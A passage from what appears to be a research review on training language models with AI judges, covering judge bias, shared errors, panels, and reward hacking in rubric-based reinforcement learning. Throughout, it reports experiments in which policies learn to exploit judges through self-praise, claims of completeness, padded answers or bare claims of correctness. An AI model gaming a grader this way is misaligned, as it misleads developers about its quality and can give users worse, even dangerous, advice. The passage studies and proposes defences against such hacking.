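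The result comes from one student model and one pair of judges. The 2.7-point difference on AlpacaEval could easily be chance, though the 7.7-point difference on Arena-Hard is harder to dismiss. The result also doesn't show what longer training would do, or how much leakage remains when developers combine the two methods by fine-tuning on a strong model's answers and then collecting preference labels from that model.

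As with self-preference, leakage has no effect on training if it raises the scores of all the policy's answers equally. It mainly misleads developers who later use the same judge to check whether the training worked, as Gunjal and colleagues did.

When asked whether a related student model had written an answer, the judges were right between 41% and 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. When shown two answers side by side, GPT-4o was right 52% of the time and Llama only 30%. A small text classifier trained on answers from the three students identified the source 82.4% of the time, so the answers did carry a recognisable trace of the teacher. Panickssery and colleagues' explanation of self-preference, that models favour text they recognise, therefore doesn't fit leakage well. The judge may instead prefer a way of writing that the student has learned.

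A rewriting experiment with GPT-4o and Gemini as the pair supports this. The leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after another model removed stylistic habits from the answers, and to 9.8% after it removed distinctive formatting. Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on writing and programming. It rose steadily with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data, with no safe threshold.

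Warning a judge about its bias toward related models doesn't seem to reduce that bias. Li and colleagues used answer pairs labelled by people to measure how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured a related model than wrongly rejected one. The difference was 17.8 points without correction and 18.3 with a warning in the prompt. It fell to 7.3 when they estimated the bias on a separate sample of similar cases and adjusted the verdicts accordingly.

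### The same wrong answers

A developer can reduce self-preference and leakage by choosing a judge from another company, if the judge's training history is also separate from the trained model's. This helps less with factual errors, because models from different companies often make the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 open models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

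Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to any reader. But two models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than two from different companies, by about 2 points on HELM and 7 on the other leaderboard. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers allowed for shared companies. Errors in the answer key may explain some of this, because two good models that both give the correct answer to a wrongly keyed question count as making the same mistake.

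Kim and colleagues tested how shared errors affect judging by using one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key and marking the other models against them. Wrong answers got credit when the judge had made the same mistake, and correct answers lost credit when the judge was wrong. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

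An example with invented numbers shows how much the overlap can matter. Suppose the judge gets 20% of all questions wrong. If its errors are unrelated to the policy's, it also gets 20% of the policy's missed questions wrong, and it chooses the same wrong option as the policy on a third of those. It therefore accepts 6.7% of the policy's wrong answers. Now suppose the judge gets half of the policy's missed questions wrong and chooses the same wrong option 60% of the time, as on HELM. It then accepts 30% of the policy's wrong answers, even though its overall accuracy is the same.

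A judge that reads an explanation might be persuaded to correct its mistake, whereas an error in an answer key stays fixed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested this more realistic case. Nine judges without an answer key marked 39 models' written answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard test that covers 14 subjects. Every model also answered the same questions as multiple choice, which showed how accurate it was and how far its choices overlapped with each judge's.

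Their measure of overlap, $\kappa_p$, is a version of Cohen's kappa. Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. Unrelated models would agree on 65.3% of the questions, mostly because both would be right. If these two agree on 80%, $\kappa_p$ is 0.42.

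All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Models that resemble an accurate judge tend to be accurate themselves, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. The correlation between similarity and marks then ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the judges and remained statistically significant for each. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, even though Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

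In a separate analysis of 130 open models available by early 2025, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If the trend has continued, replacing an old judge with a better one will reduce the number of errors, but the policy will share a larger proportion of those that remain.

In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from six families for shared errors, using a better baseline than chance. One measure counts how often two models fail on the same question beyond what its difficulty would predict, and gives more weight to easy questions. The other counts how often two models choose the same wrong option, allowing for how likely the other models were to choose it. Some of the links they found were between models from different companies, including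 GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The researchers estimated these links on 1,000 questions in biology and psychology, then had GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B judge answers to 1,000 questions in law and business. A judge's approval of a model's answers was less reliable when the two were more closely linked. The rank correlations for the two measures were 0.51 and 0.52 on the law and business questions, and 0.44 and 0.46 on a set of mathematics problems.

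This is the closest the evidence comes to an expert field, but answering multiple-choice law questions is very different from giving legal advice. The correlations may also partly reflect a model's weakness rather than a link between the models. A weak model gives more wrong answers, which makes any judge's approvals of it less reliable and gives it more opportunities to fail alongside the judge. Without the extra weight on easy questions, the correlation for joint failures falls to 0.29 in law and business and 0.03 in mathematics.

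### When a panel helps

A developer who distrusts one judge can ask three and take the majority verdict. As with a panel of experts, this roughly halves the error rate if each judge errs on 20% of pairs and the errors are independent, because at least two must then err together:

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.096 + 0.008 = 10.4\%$$

If three judges are all wrong on the same 20% of pairs, their majority vote is also wrong on those pairs, so the developer pays for two extra judges without gaining accuracy.

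Real judges fall somewhere in between. *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, discussed earlier, found an average correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading judges. In a simple model of this, all the judges give the same verdict, right or wrong, on 42% of pairs and judge independently on the rest.

| Each judge errs on 20% of pairs | Independent | Correlation of 0.42 | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
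| Majority of three is wrong | 10.4% | 14.4% | 20% |
| Majority of a very large panel is wrong | about 0% | 8.4% | 20% |
| Unanimous verdicts of three that are wrong | 1.5% | 12.3% | 20% |

Adding judges removes the independent errors but never brings the error rate below 8.4%. The last row matters to developers who keep only the labels on which all the judges agree. About one in eight of those labels is still wrong when the judges' errors are correlated, whereas independent judges would leave very few mistakes.

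Kuai and colleagues tried giving less weight to judges that duplicate one another. A simple majority vote of their three judges was right on 84.7% of verdicts. Weighting the judges by their past accuracy raised this to 88.1%, and also penalising links among the judges and with the model under evaluation raised it to 88.2%. Nearly all of the gain came from giving more weight to the more accurate judges. A panel of three equally good judges would test the penalty better, because one of these judges, GPT-5, is much stronger than the other two.

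Panels still help with errors that judges don't share, such as favoring one company's style. A panel can also do well when the questions are narrow, as the panel in *FinResearchBench II* did.

### A mistake that training can't see

Suppose the policy and the judge both treat ibuprofen as safe to take with warfarin. If the policy writes four answers that all recommend ibuprofen, the judge may give them all the same score, say 0.8. Each answer then has an advantage of zero in GRPO, so training doesn't correct the mistake.

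Suppose that one of the four answers, by chance, correctly warns the patient. The judge rates the warning as needlessly alarming and gives it 0.5. The mean is 0.725 and the standard deviation 0.13, so the warning gets an advantage of −1.73 and the other three answers get +0.58 each. Training therefore makes the policy less likely to give the right answer. Soft labels don't help, because the judge may be quite confident. The developer won't see the problem in the training scores either, because they rise as the policy learns to agree with the judge.

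An error shared by the judge and the trained model would probably not last long on an everyday subject, because many sources contradict it and any annotator or user can point it out. But a specialised question may appear in only a few sources, which both models were trained on, and the people who could spot the error aren't reading the answers. For example, from 1984 American courts generally deferred to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, until the Supreme Court ended that rule in June 2024. Two models whose training text stopped earlier that year would both give the old rule, which forty years of case law supported. A judge from another company with the same cut-off date would make the same error, and so would a panel of such judges. To correct the trained model, somebody has to supply the new ruling through an expert's label, a reference answer or a search.

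Models have improved when trained with judges that had no more knowledge than they did, which is the best argument against the view that shared errors make such training fail. Lee and colleagues' dialogue policy improved with a judge from the same checkpoint, and Yuan and colleagues' model improved by judging its own answers.

The two experiments show that a judge can be useful even if it has no more knowledge than the policy. But both measured average preferences on general tasks. Neither picked out questions on which the judge and policy started with the same wrong answer and checked whether training had corrected it. A policy's average rating could rise because its responses became clearer, better organised and more faithful to instructions, even if it still made every one of those errors.

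Goel and colleagues offer some evidence on why a model improves when it learns from another model's labels. They trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. Training raised the larger models' accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%. The larger models gained more on tasks where the two models' errors differed more. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models. The smaller models had first been fine-tuned for each task, so their labels, unlike those of a judge from the policy's own checkpoint, could carry knowledge that the model being trained lacked.

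## How training exploits a judge's errors

Training can't correct an error that the judge and the policy share, and it may teach the policy to exploit an error that only the judge makes.

Developers usually check a judge on a fixed set of answers before training. Suppose a judge is right about 95% of ordinary answers to health questions, but only about 10% of answers that end by claiming to cover everything the patient needs to know. If one answer in a thousand in the fixed set makes that claim, the judge is right 94.9% of the time and nobody notices the flaw. But answers that make the claim tend to outscore the answers they are compared with, so reinforcement learning makes the claim more common. Once 60% of the policy's answers contain it, the same judge is right only 44% of the time.

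DPO on a fixed set of pairs gives the policy less opportunity to exploit the judge's errors, because the judge labels only answers that already exist. The policy can still learn a bias from those labels.

### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score for an answer $y$ to a question $x$ as a sum of three parts:

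$$J(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the bias, meaning the combined effect of features that the judge wrongly rewards or punishes, and $\epsilon$ is noise. The policy can learn to exploit the bias because it is consistent, unlike the noise, which acts like random flips in preference labels.

The score that training maximises, here $J$, is the proxy reward. A gold evaluation is a more trusted assessment that developers keep out of training. Reward hacking is a rise in the proxy reward that does not come with better answers. In terms of the formula, as training time $t$ passes,

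$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[B] > 0 \quad \text{while} \quad \frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{true}}] \le 0$$

Under this strict definition, a policy that picks up a bias while its answers are still improving isn't hacking, even if it would have improved more with a better judge.

Suppose the warfarin warning deserves a score of 0.8 and the ibuprofen answer 0.4, but the judge adds 0.5 to any answer that praises itself. An ibuprofen answer with self-praise scores 0.9, which is higher than the warning without it. A warning with self-praise would score 1.3, so in principle the policy could get the extra 0.5 and still give good advice.

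### CHERRL: a bias of known size

In ordinary training, nobody can observe $r_{\text{true}}$ and $B$ separately. Wang and colleagues therefore built CHERRL, a training environment in which they add the bias themselves. One judge scores each answer against a rubric, and a second judge checks the answer for one chosen feature. Both are Qwen3.5-27B. The proxy reward is

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\, b$$

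where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise. The clean score stands in for true quality, although it comes from a language model that has biases of its own.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two tasks, HealthBench and VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following prompts. On each task they tried four biases in separate runs, with the second judge rewarding particular words, kind wishes, praise of the answer itself, or a fixed layout. They defined the start of hacking as the first step at which the proxy reward had diverged from the clean score and the rewarded feature was common among the highest-scoring answers. Because any cut-off is arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most frequent result.

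| Added bias | Task | Hacking begins at step | Odds ratio, first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |
| Wording | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
| Wording | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 |
| Format | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 |
| Tone | VerInstruct | no hacking | – |
| Format | HealthBench | no hacking | – |

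The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor answers before any hacking. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in poor answers. The bonus was the same size in every run, but the policy exploited a feature sooner if good answers already tended to have it, presumably because training reinforced the feature along with the good content. Six runs are too few to establish this, but the policy exploited the features in much the same order when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

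Wang and colleagues suspect that the rewarded feature was so rare in the two runs without hacking that the policy needed more time to find it. A run without hacking is therefore weak evidence that a judge is sound, because hacking might still appear with another policy or in a longer run.

The format bias also spread slowly after the policy found it. Qwen3-4B produced the required layout in only 66% of attempts when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

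Hacking reduced the models' scores on the tasks they had trained for. On HealthBench, the base model scored 42.8, and clean training raised this to 47.4. Training with the wording bias gave 44.4 and with the tone bias 43.2, both slightly above the base model. Training with the self-praise bias gave 36.1, well below it. Hacking began much later with this bias than with the other two, so hacking that starts late isn't necessarily mild. On an instruction-following benchmark, the base model scored 31.7 and clean training gave 33.3, while the three hacked models scored 27.3, 27.3 and 23.7.

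Some of the damage barely showed up on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark on which a language model compares answers. The model trained with the tone bias scored 10.7, compared with 10.6 after clean training. Wang and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard's judge may also be biased toward the learned style.

### Mistakes in applying a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for reward hacking with ordinary judges, rather than with a planted bias as in CHERRL. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions that came with ready-made rubrics. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini in one set of runs and GPT-OSS-120B in the other.

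For the gold evaluation, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers as the training judge, so any difference in scores must come from how they applied the criteria. On the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%. The lower figure is close to the median agreement with experts in the larger health-care review, so many developers would have accepted GPT-4o-mini on this evidence.

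Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit. The exploitation rate is the share of that new credit, weighted by the criteria's points, that all three panel models reject. If the policy gains credit for criteria worth 40 points and all three models reject criteria worth 26 of those points, the rate is 65%.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
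|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score rose steeply while the panel's score levelled off. By the end, the panel judged about two thirds of the newly credited medical content to be missing or wrong. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points, so the problem wasn't limited to small policies.

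The result was milder on HealthBench, again with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450. The paper reports that this lost a quarter of the gain, but the loss is about a fifth when calculated from its scores. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9% and finished at 31.6%. Training with the weaker judge therefore still helped overall, but stopping at step 200 would have produced a better model.

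The researchers had GPT-5.4 explain why the training judge was wrong in each of 53,447 cases. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer implied but never stated, or stated without the required reason. In the other 29%, the answer made a related claim instead of the right one, or only touched on the topic. The judge could make any of these mistakes on a criterion that requires the answer to explain why ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions.

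### When the rubric rewards the wrong answer

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a poor answer if the rubric leaves something out. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the answers of the medical policy trained with the stronger judge with the base model's on 500 questions. The three panel models judged each pair twice, once with the question's rubric and once with general instructions.

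The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when it didn't. The panel also rated both models' answers without the rubric, scoring several qualities from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
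| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. A longer answer has more chances to include what such a rubric lists. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoids" criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

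Meeting more of the "contains" criteria correlated with making more incorrect claims, but had almost no correlation with the proportion of claims that were wrong. The policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't retrain with a better-balanced rubric to see whether the problem went away.

The general instructions weren't neutral either. Judges had to rate conciseness, pay special attention to false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These criteria are reasonable for medical answers, but they penalise what the rubrics encouraged. Some of the reversal from 85.8% to 78.4% may therefore reflect the choice of instructions. The drop in factual correctness is harder to explain this way.

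The effect was weaker on HealthBench questions, whose physician-written rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults. The overall rating fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the original questions. On 33% of prompts without a tie, the trained model did better than the base model under the rubric but worse under the general instructions, compared with 70% on the original questions. But the trained model hadn't been trained on HealthBench's rubrics, so this doesn't show that training on physicians' rubrics would do less harm.

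One way to close the gaps in a rubric is to search for them before training. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a bad answer that satisfies every criterion, and the system revises the rubric to catch it. In one example, the original rubric required only the capital of France, so an answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia got full marks. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other methods. But the same model writes the bad answers, confirms their faults and repairs the rubric, so it will probably miss gaps that can only be found with knowledge it lacks.

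### A gold evaluation made of models

The exploitation rates depend on the panel being right, and the panel contains no physicians. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its decisions with those of medical experts on about 3,200 answer-criterion pairs. The macro-F1 scores were 79.7 for GPT-5.4, 80.6 for Gemini 3 Pro, 80.9 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 80.5 for the panel's unanimous rejections. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3, but GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, close to the panel's score.

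The stronger training judge was therefore about as good as the panel meant to catch its mistakes. These scores give little reason to assume that the panel was right when all three of its models rejected a criterion the judge had credited. Their agreement is some evidence against the judge, but weaker evidence if the three share errors. The 15–21% exploitation rate for GPT-OSS-120B could be partly hacking and partly mistaken rejections by the panel.

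The evidence against GPT-4o-mini as a judge is stronger. The model agreed less with the experts, its exploitation rate rose during training, and the policy's HealthBench score declined. If the panel's rate of mistaken rejections was constant, those mistakes alone could not have caused the rise in the exploitation rate.

Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates a conservative lower bound, because a credit counts as wrong only if all three models reject it. This rule makes the rates conservative compared with a majority vote of the same models, but it doesn't guarantee that physicians would reject at least as many credits, since all three models can wrongly reject the same credit.

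Worse, the panel and the training judge may accept the same false claim. The proxy reward and the gold evaluation would then both rise, and the study would report an improvement even though a physician would find the advice dangerous.

The expert check also used answers written by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, neither of which had been trained against these judges. Agreement with experts on ordinary answers is weak evidence of how well the panel or the training judge would agree with them on the unusual answers that appear late in training. To find out whether training has improved medical advice, a developer needs physicians to read answers from late in the run, preferably both with and without the rubric.

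### Detecting hacking during training

The proxy reward does not show when the panel's score starts to fall. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, the proxy reward was still at or near its highest point when training ended, long after the panel's score had peaked. Developers can periodically score a sample of answers with stronger judges, but that requires extra model calls throughout the run.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write answers, then calculate how probable the same policy finds those answers without the rubric. The average difference in log-probability per token is the self-internalisation gap:

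$$\Delta = \text{average}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\right]$$

The gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to answer without the rubric as it would if it could read it. The policy had much to learn on medical questions, where the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when the rubric was in its prompt, while the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini never exceeded 0.38 without the rubric.

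Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. The gap reached its best value within 100 steps of when the panel's score did, so a developer could have used it to decide roughly when to stop training.

This signal can't detect an incomplete rubric, because it measures only how far the policy has absorbed the rubric's criteria. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the base model.

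A language model can also look for hacking in the training logs. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the questions, answers and overall scores, but not the separate clean score. It compares early and late answers, guesses what the policy is exploiting, and runs code to find when the pattern began. Its best version found the hacking in all six CHERRL runs where it occurred and dated the start to within 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor, which judged samples from each step separately, missed three of the six. The comparison included only runs with hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

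### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

Developers would rather find a judge's flaws before training, but a list of flaws doesn't show which ones matter. In Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the researchers argue that a flaw needs two things to be exploited. The policy has to produce the pattern, and the judge has to reward it. They call the product of the two rates the pattern's exposure. With 256 answers per training step,

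$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

where $p$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that show the pattern and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of those answers that the judge wrongly accepts. Exposure is the number of undeserved rewards the pattern can expect at each step.

In one run, the judge accepted one pattern 61% of the time and another 90% of the time. The policy produced the first in 2.13% of its answers and the second in only 0.59%, so their exposures were 3.3 and about 1.4. The policy exploited the first pattern from step 60, although anyone who tested only the judge would have worried more about the second.

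Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics with GRPO in 36 main runs, using seven judges that compared each answer with a reference. They studied 14 patterns of empty or manipulative answers, such as a bare claim to be correct, that made no real attempt at the problem. They recorded each pattern's exposure before training.

The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of those runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs and the highest false-positive rate in 6, and it was the pattern the policy produced most often in 2. Six further runs were chosen so that exposure disagreed with either the false-positive rate or the frequency. The first exploited pattern again had the highest exposure in all six, and exploitation began within the range of steps predicted from exposure.

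It doesn't predict what happens afterwards. In several runs, a second pattern that the judge accepted more often later overtook the first.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the starting policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO explains why. In a group of eight answers of which the judge accepts a share $q$, each accepted answer gets the advantage

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1 - q)}{8q}}$$

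Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems, which gives each accepted answer an advantage of about 1.9. They accepted about 64% of answers to easy problems, which lowers the advantage to 0.7. Training therefore reinforces an empty answer that the judge accepts much more strongly when few honest attempts succeed. If the same holds outside mathematics, specialist questions that a policy usually gets wrong would be the riskiest to train on with a flawed judge.

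A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not reliably predict whether the policy would exploit it. Lyu and colleagues compared a small DeepSeek model with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to check answers. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers, at 97.9% against 93.3%, but fine-tuning had also made it much more likely to accept two of the empty patterns. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. An accurate judge can still be robust, however. The policy never exploited xVerify, another specialised judge, which was 98.5% accurate.

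Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original policy showed any of the 14 patterns, and runs from an unseeded starting policy showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The researchers therefore planted the patterns in the fine-tuning data, in about a quarter of the examples for the main runs and 3–4% for the later six. The experiments used one small policy and integer-answer problems, and could detect only patterns the researchers already knew about. Exposure would be harder to measure for medical advice, because someone would first have to think of the pattern and then establish how often the judge was wrong to accept it.

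Newer judges may also have fewer of these flaws. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 test patterns on at most 1.5% of problems, so the researchers didn't train against it. That result doesn't cover subtler flaws, such as giving credit for a partly met criterion.

### Rubric dropout

A policy can exploit a rubric partly because the rubric stays the same. If one criterion asks for a well-organised answer and the judge accepts any answer that opens with a tidy list, the policy gets that reward at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the reward less predictable by leaving out a random share of the criteria, typically 30% or 50%, at each training step. All the answers to one question in that step are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The judge still checks every criterion in a single call, so dropout requires no extra judging.

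Before GRPO standardises the rewards, dropout shrinks an answer's average lead over its group by the same factor for every answer, so it doesn't change which answers training favours on average. It adds noise, though, and adds most to leads that depend on one criterion. With a dropout rate $f$, the variance of the lead is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $w_k$ is a criterion's weight and $\delta_k$ is the difference between the answer's result on it and the group's average. Suppose two answers each lead by 10 points, one through a single criterion and the other through ten criteria worth a point each. At 50% dropout, both leads average 5 points, but the standard deviation is 5 for the first and about 1.6 for the second. Training should then learn a trick that satisfies one criterion more slowly than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and haven't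 shown that it explains their results.

The same property could weaken an important safety criterion. If dropout removes the pharmacist's instruction not to take ibuprofen, the plain warning scores 0.60, while an answer that permits ibuprofen but explains the risk and lists the signs of bleeding scores 0.80, so training favours the dangerous answer in that step. Other steps counteract this, but a developer might prefer never to drop such a criterion. Yang and colleagues mention this option but did not test it.

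They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, for the gold evaluation. The test questions came from HealthBench's hard subset and from ResearchQA. Without dropout, the gold judge's medical score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The table gives the average gold score between steps 400 and 600.

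| Policy | Medical: no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropout usually helped, and it helped more in science. On the medical questions, the 8B model did best with half the criteria dropped, but dropping 60% was slightly worse than dropping none. Dropping similarly worded criteria together, so that a near-copy of a dropped criterion couldn't keep rewarding the same trick, added another 0.8 to 2.8 points.

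Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the 8B model lost 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. Its peak without dropout was 67.5%, and stopping there would have produced a much better model than training to the end with dropout, so dropout is most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop.

The medical gains may be due to chance, because nearly every figure in the table comes from a single training run. Yang and colleagues repeated only one run, for the 4B medical model with 50% dropout. The two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The 3.1-point difference between these identical set-ups is larger than any medical gain in the table. The 8B model's science gains of 6 to 7 points are more convincing, but they also come from single runs, with a language model grading the answers.

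## Combining expert labels with judge labels

A developer who can't pay experts to label a whole training set can often pay for a few hundred labels. At the $16 a judgement estimated for the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, 300 labels would cost $4,800. Adding them to 10,000 judge labels would do little, because they would make up only 3% of the set, and Lee and colleagues found no gain from a simple mixture of human and AI labels. Expert labels are more useful on carefully chosen items or on the types of question the judge handles badly. They are also more useful for measuring the judge's bias or as examples for the judge to learn from.

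### Routing doubtful items to experts

In routing, the judge labels every pair, and experts label only the pairs where their judgment should help most. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to learn which items should go to people and which to an AI.

One way to choose the pairs is to estimate how much information each label would provide. Liu, Shi and Sun explain that under the Bradley-Terry model, this information is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the reward model's current probability that the first answer wins. It also grows with the difference between the two answers on the features the reward model uses. If that difference is the same, labeling a pair with $p$ at 50% gives about five times as much information as labeling one at 95% (0.25 against 0.0475). The same calculation can help choose the expert, because annotators differ in how reliable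 they are on each kind of question.

But the rule depends on the reward model's own estimate of $p$. If the reward model assigns a 99% probability to the ibuprofen answer being better, the pair scores 0.0099 and goes to the back of the queue.

Disagreement between judges is another possible signal, which Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used during reinforcement learning in *Judging the Judges*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on the medical and science rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues' work, and had two judges rate each answer from 1 to 5. They used each judge's probabilities for the five ratings to calculate its average rating $E$ and the variance $V$. A judge's weight in the combined reward is $1/(1+V)$, so a judge counts for less when its probabilities are spread more widely across the ratings.

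Suppose one judge assigns 90% probability to a rating of 4 and 10% to 5, while the other assigns 50% each to 2 and 4. Their average ratings are 4.1 and 3.0, and their weights are 0.92 and 0.50. The combined rating is 3.7, compared with 3.55 for a plain average.

If the judges' ratings of an answer are too far apart, the method sets that answer's reward to the average for the rest of its group. The answer's advantage in GRPO is then zero, so the model doesn't learn from that answer. For medicine, the cut-off was 1.2 points on the five-point scale.

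| Training judges | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 25.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 30.7% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, disputed answers dropped | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, disputed answers dropped | 36.4% |

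Neither averaging nor confidence weighting alone beat the best single judge, but dropping disputed answers improved results for both pairs of judges. On GPQA-Diamond, the best combination scored 41.2% and the best single judge scored 40.6%, but the difference was not significant.

The medical result is less certain than it looks in the table. GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the grader for the final test, although the combined method also came first when GLM-5.3-Flash regraded the answers. The researchers also chose the cut-off using 1,000 HealthBench questions that overlap with the final test. On those questions, dropping 5% of answers raised the score from 31.4% to 33.0%, while dropping 2% lowered it to 27.3%. It's hard to see why dropping so few answers would do that much harm, so variation between training runs may explain part of both changes.

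No experts took part in this study, but the disputed answers are obvious candidates for expert review. Liu and colleagues warn that dropping these answers could remove cases in which one judge correctly spots a danger that the other misses. Experts would have to review a sample between rounds of training, since even 5% of ProMedical's 80,000 answers would be 4,000.

Disagreement can't reveal an error that both judges make. Suppose two judges each err on 20% of 1,000 pairs, with the correlation of 0.42 that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found among leading judges. In the simple model used earlier for panels, the pairs divide like this:

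| Judges' verdicts | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both right | 707 |
| They disagree | 186 |
| Both wrong | 107 |

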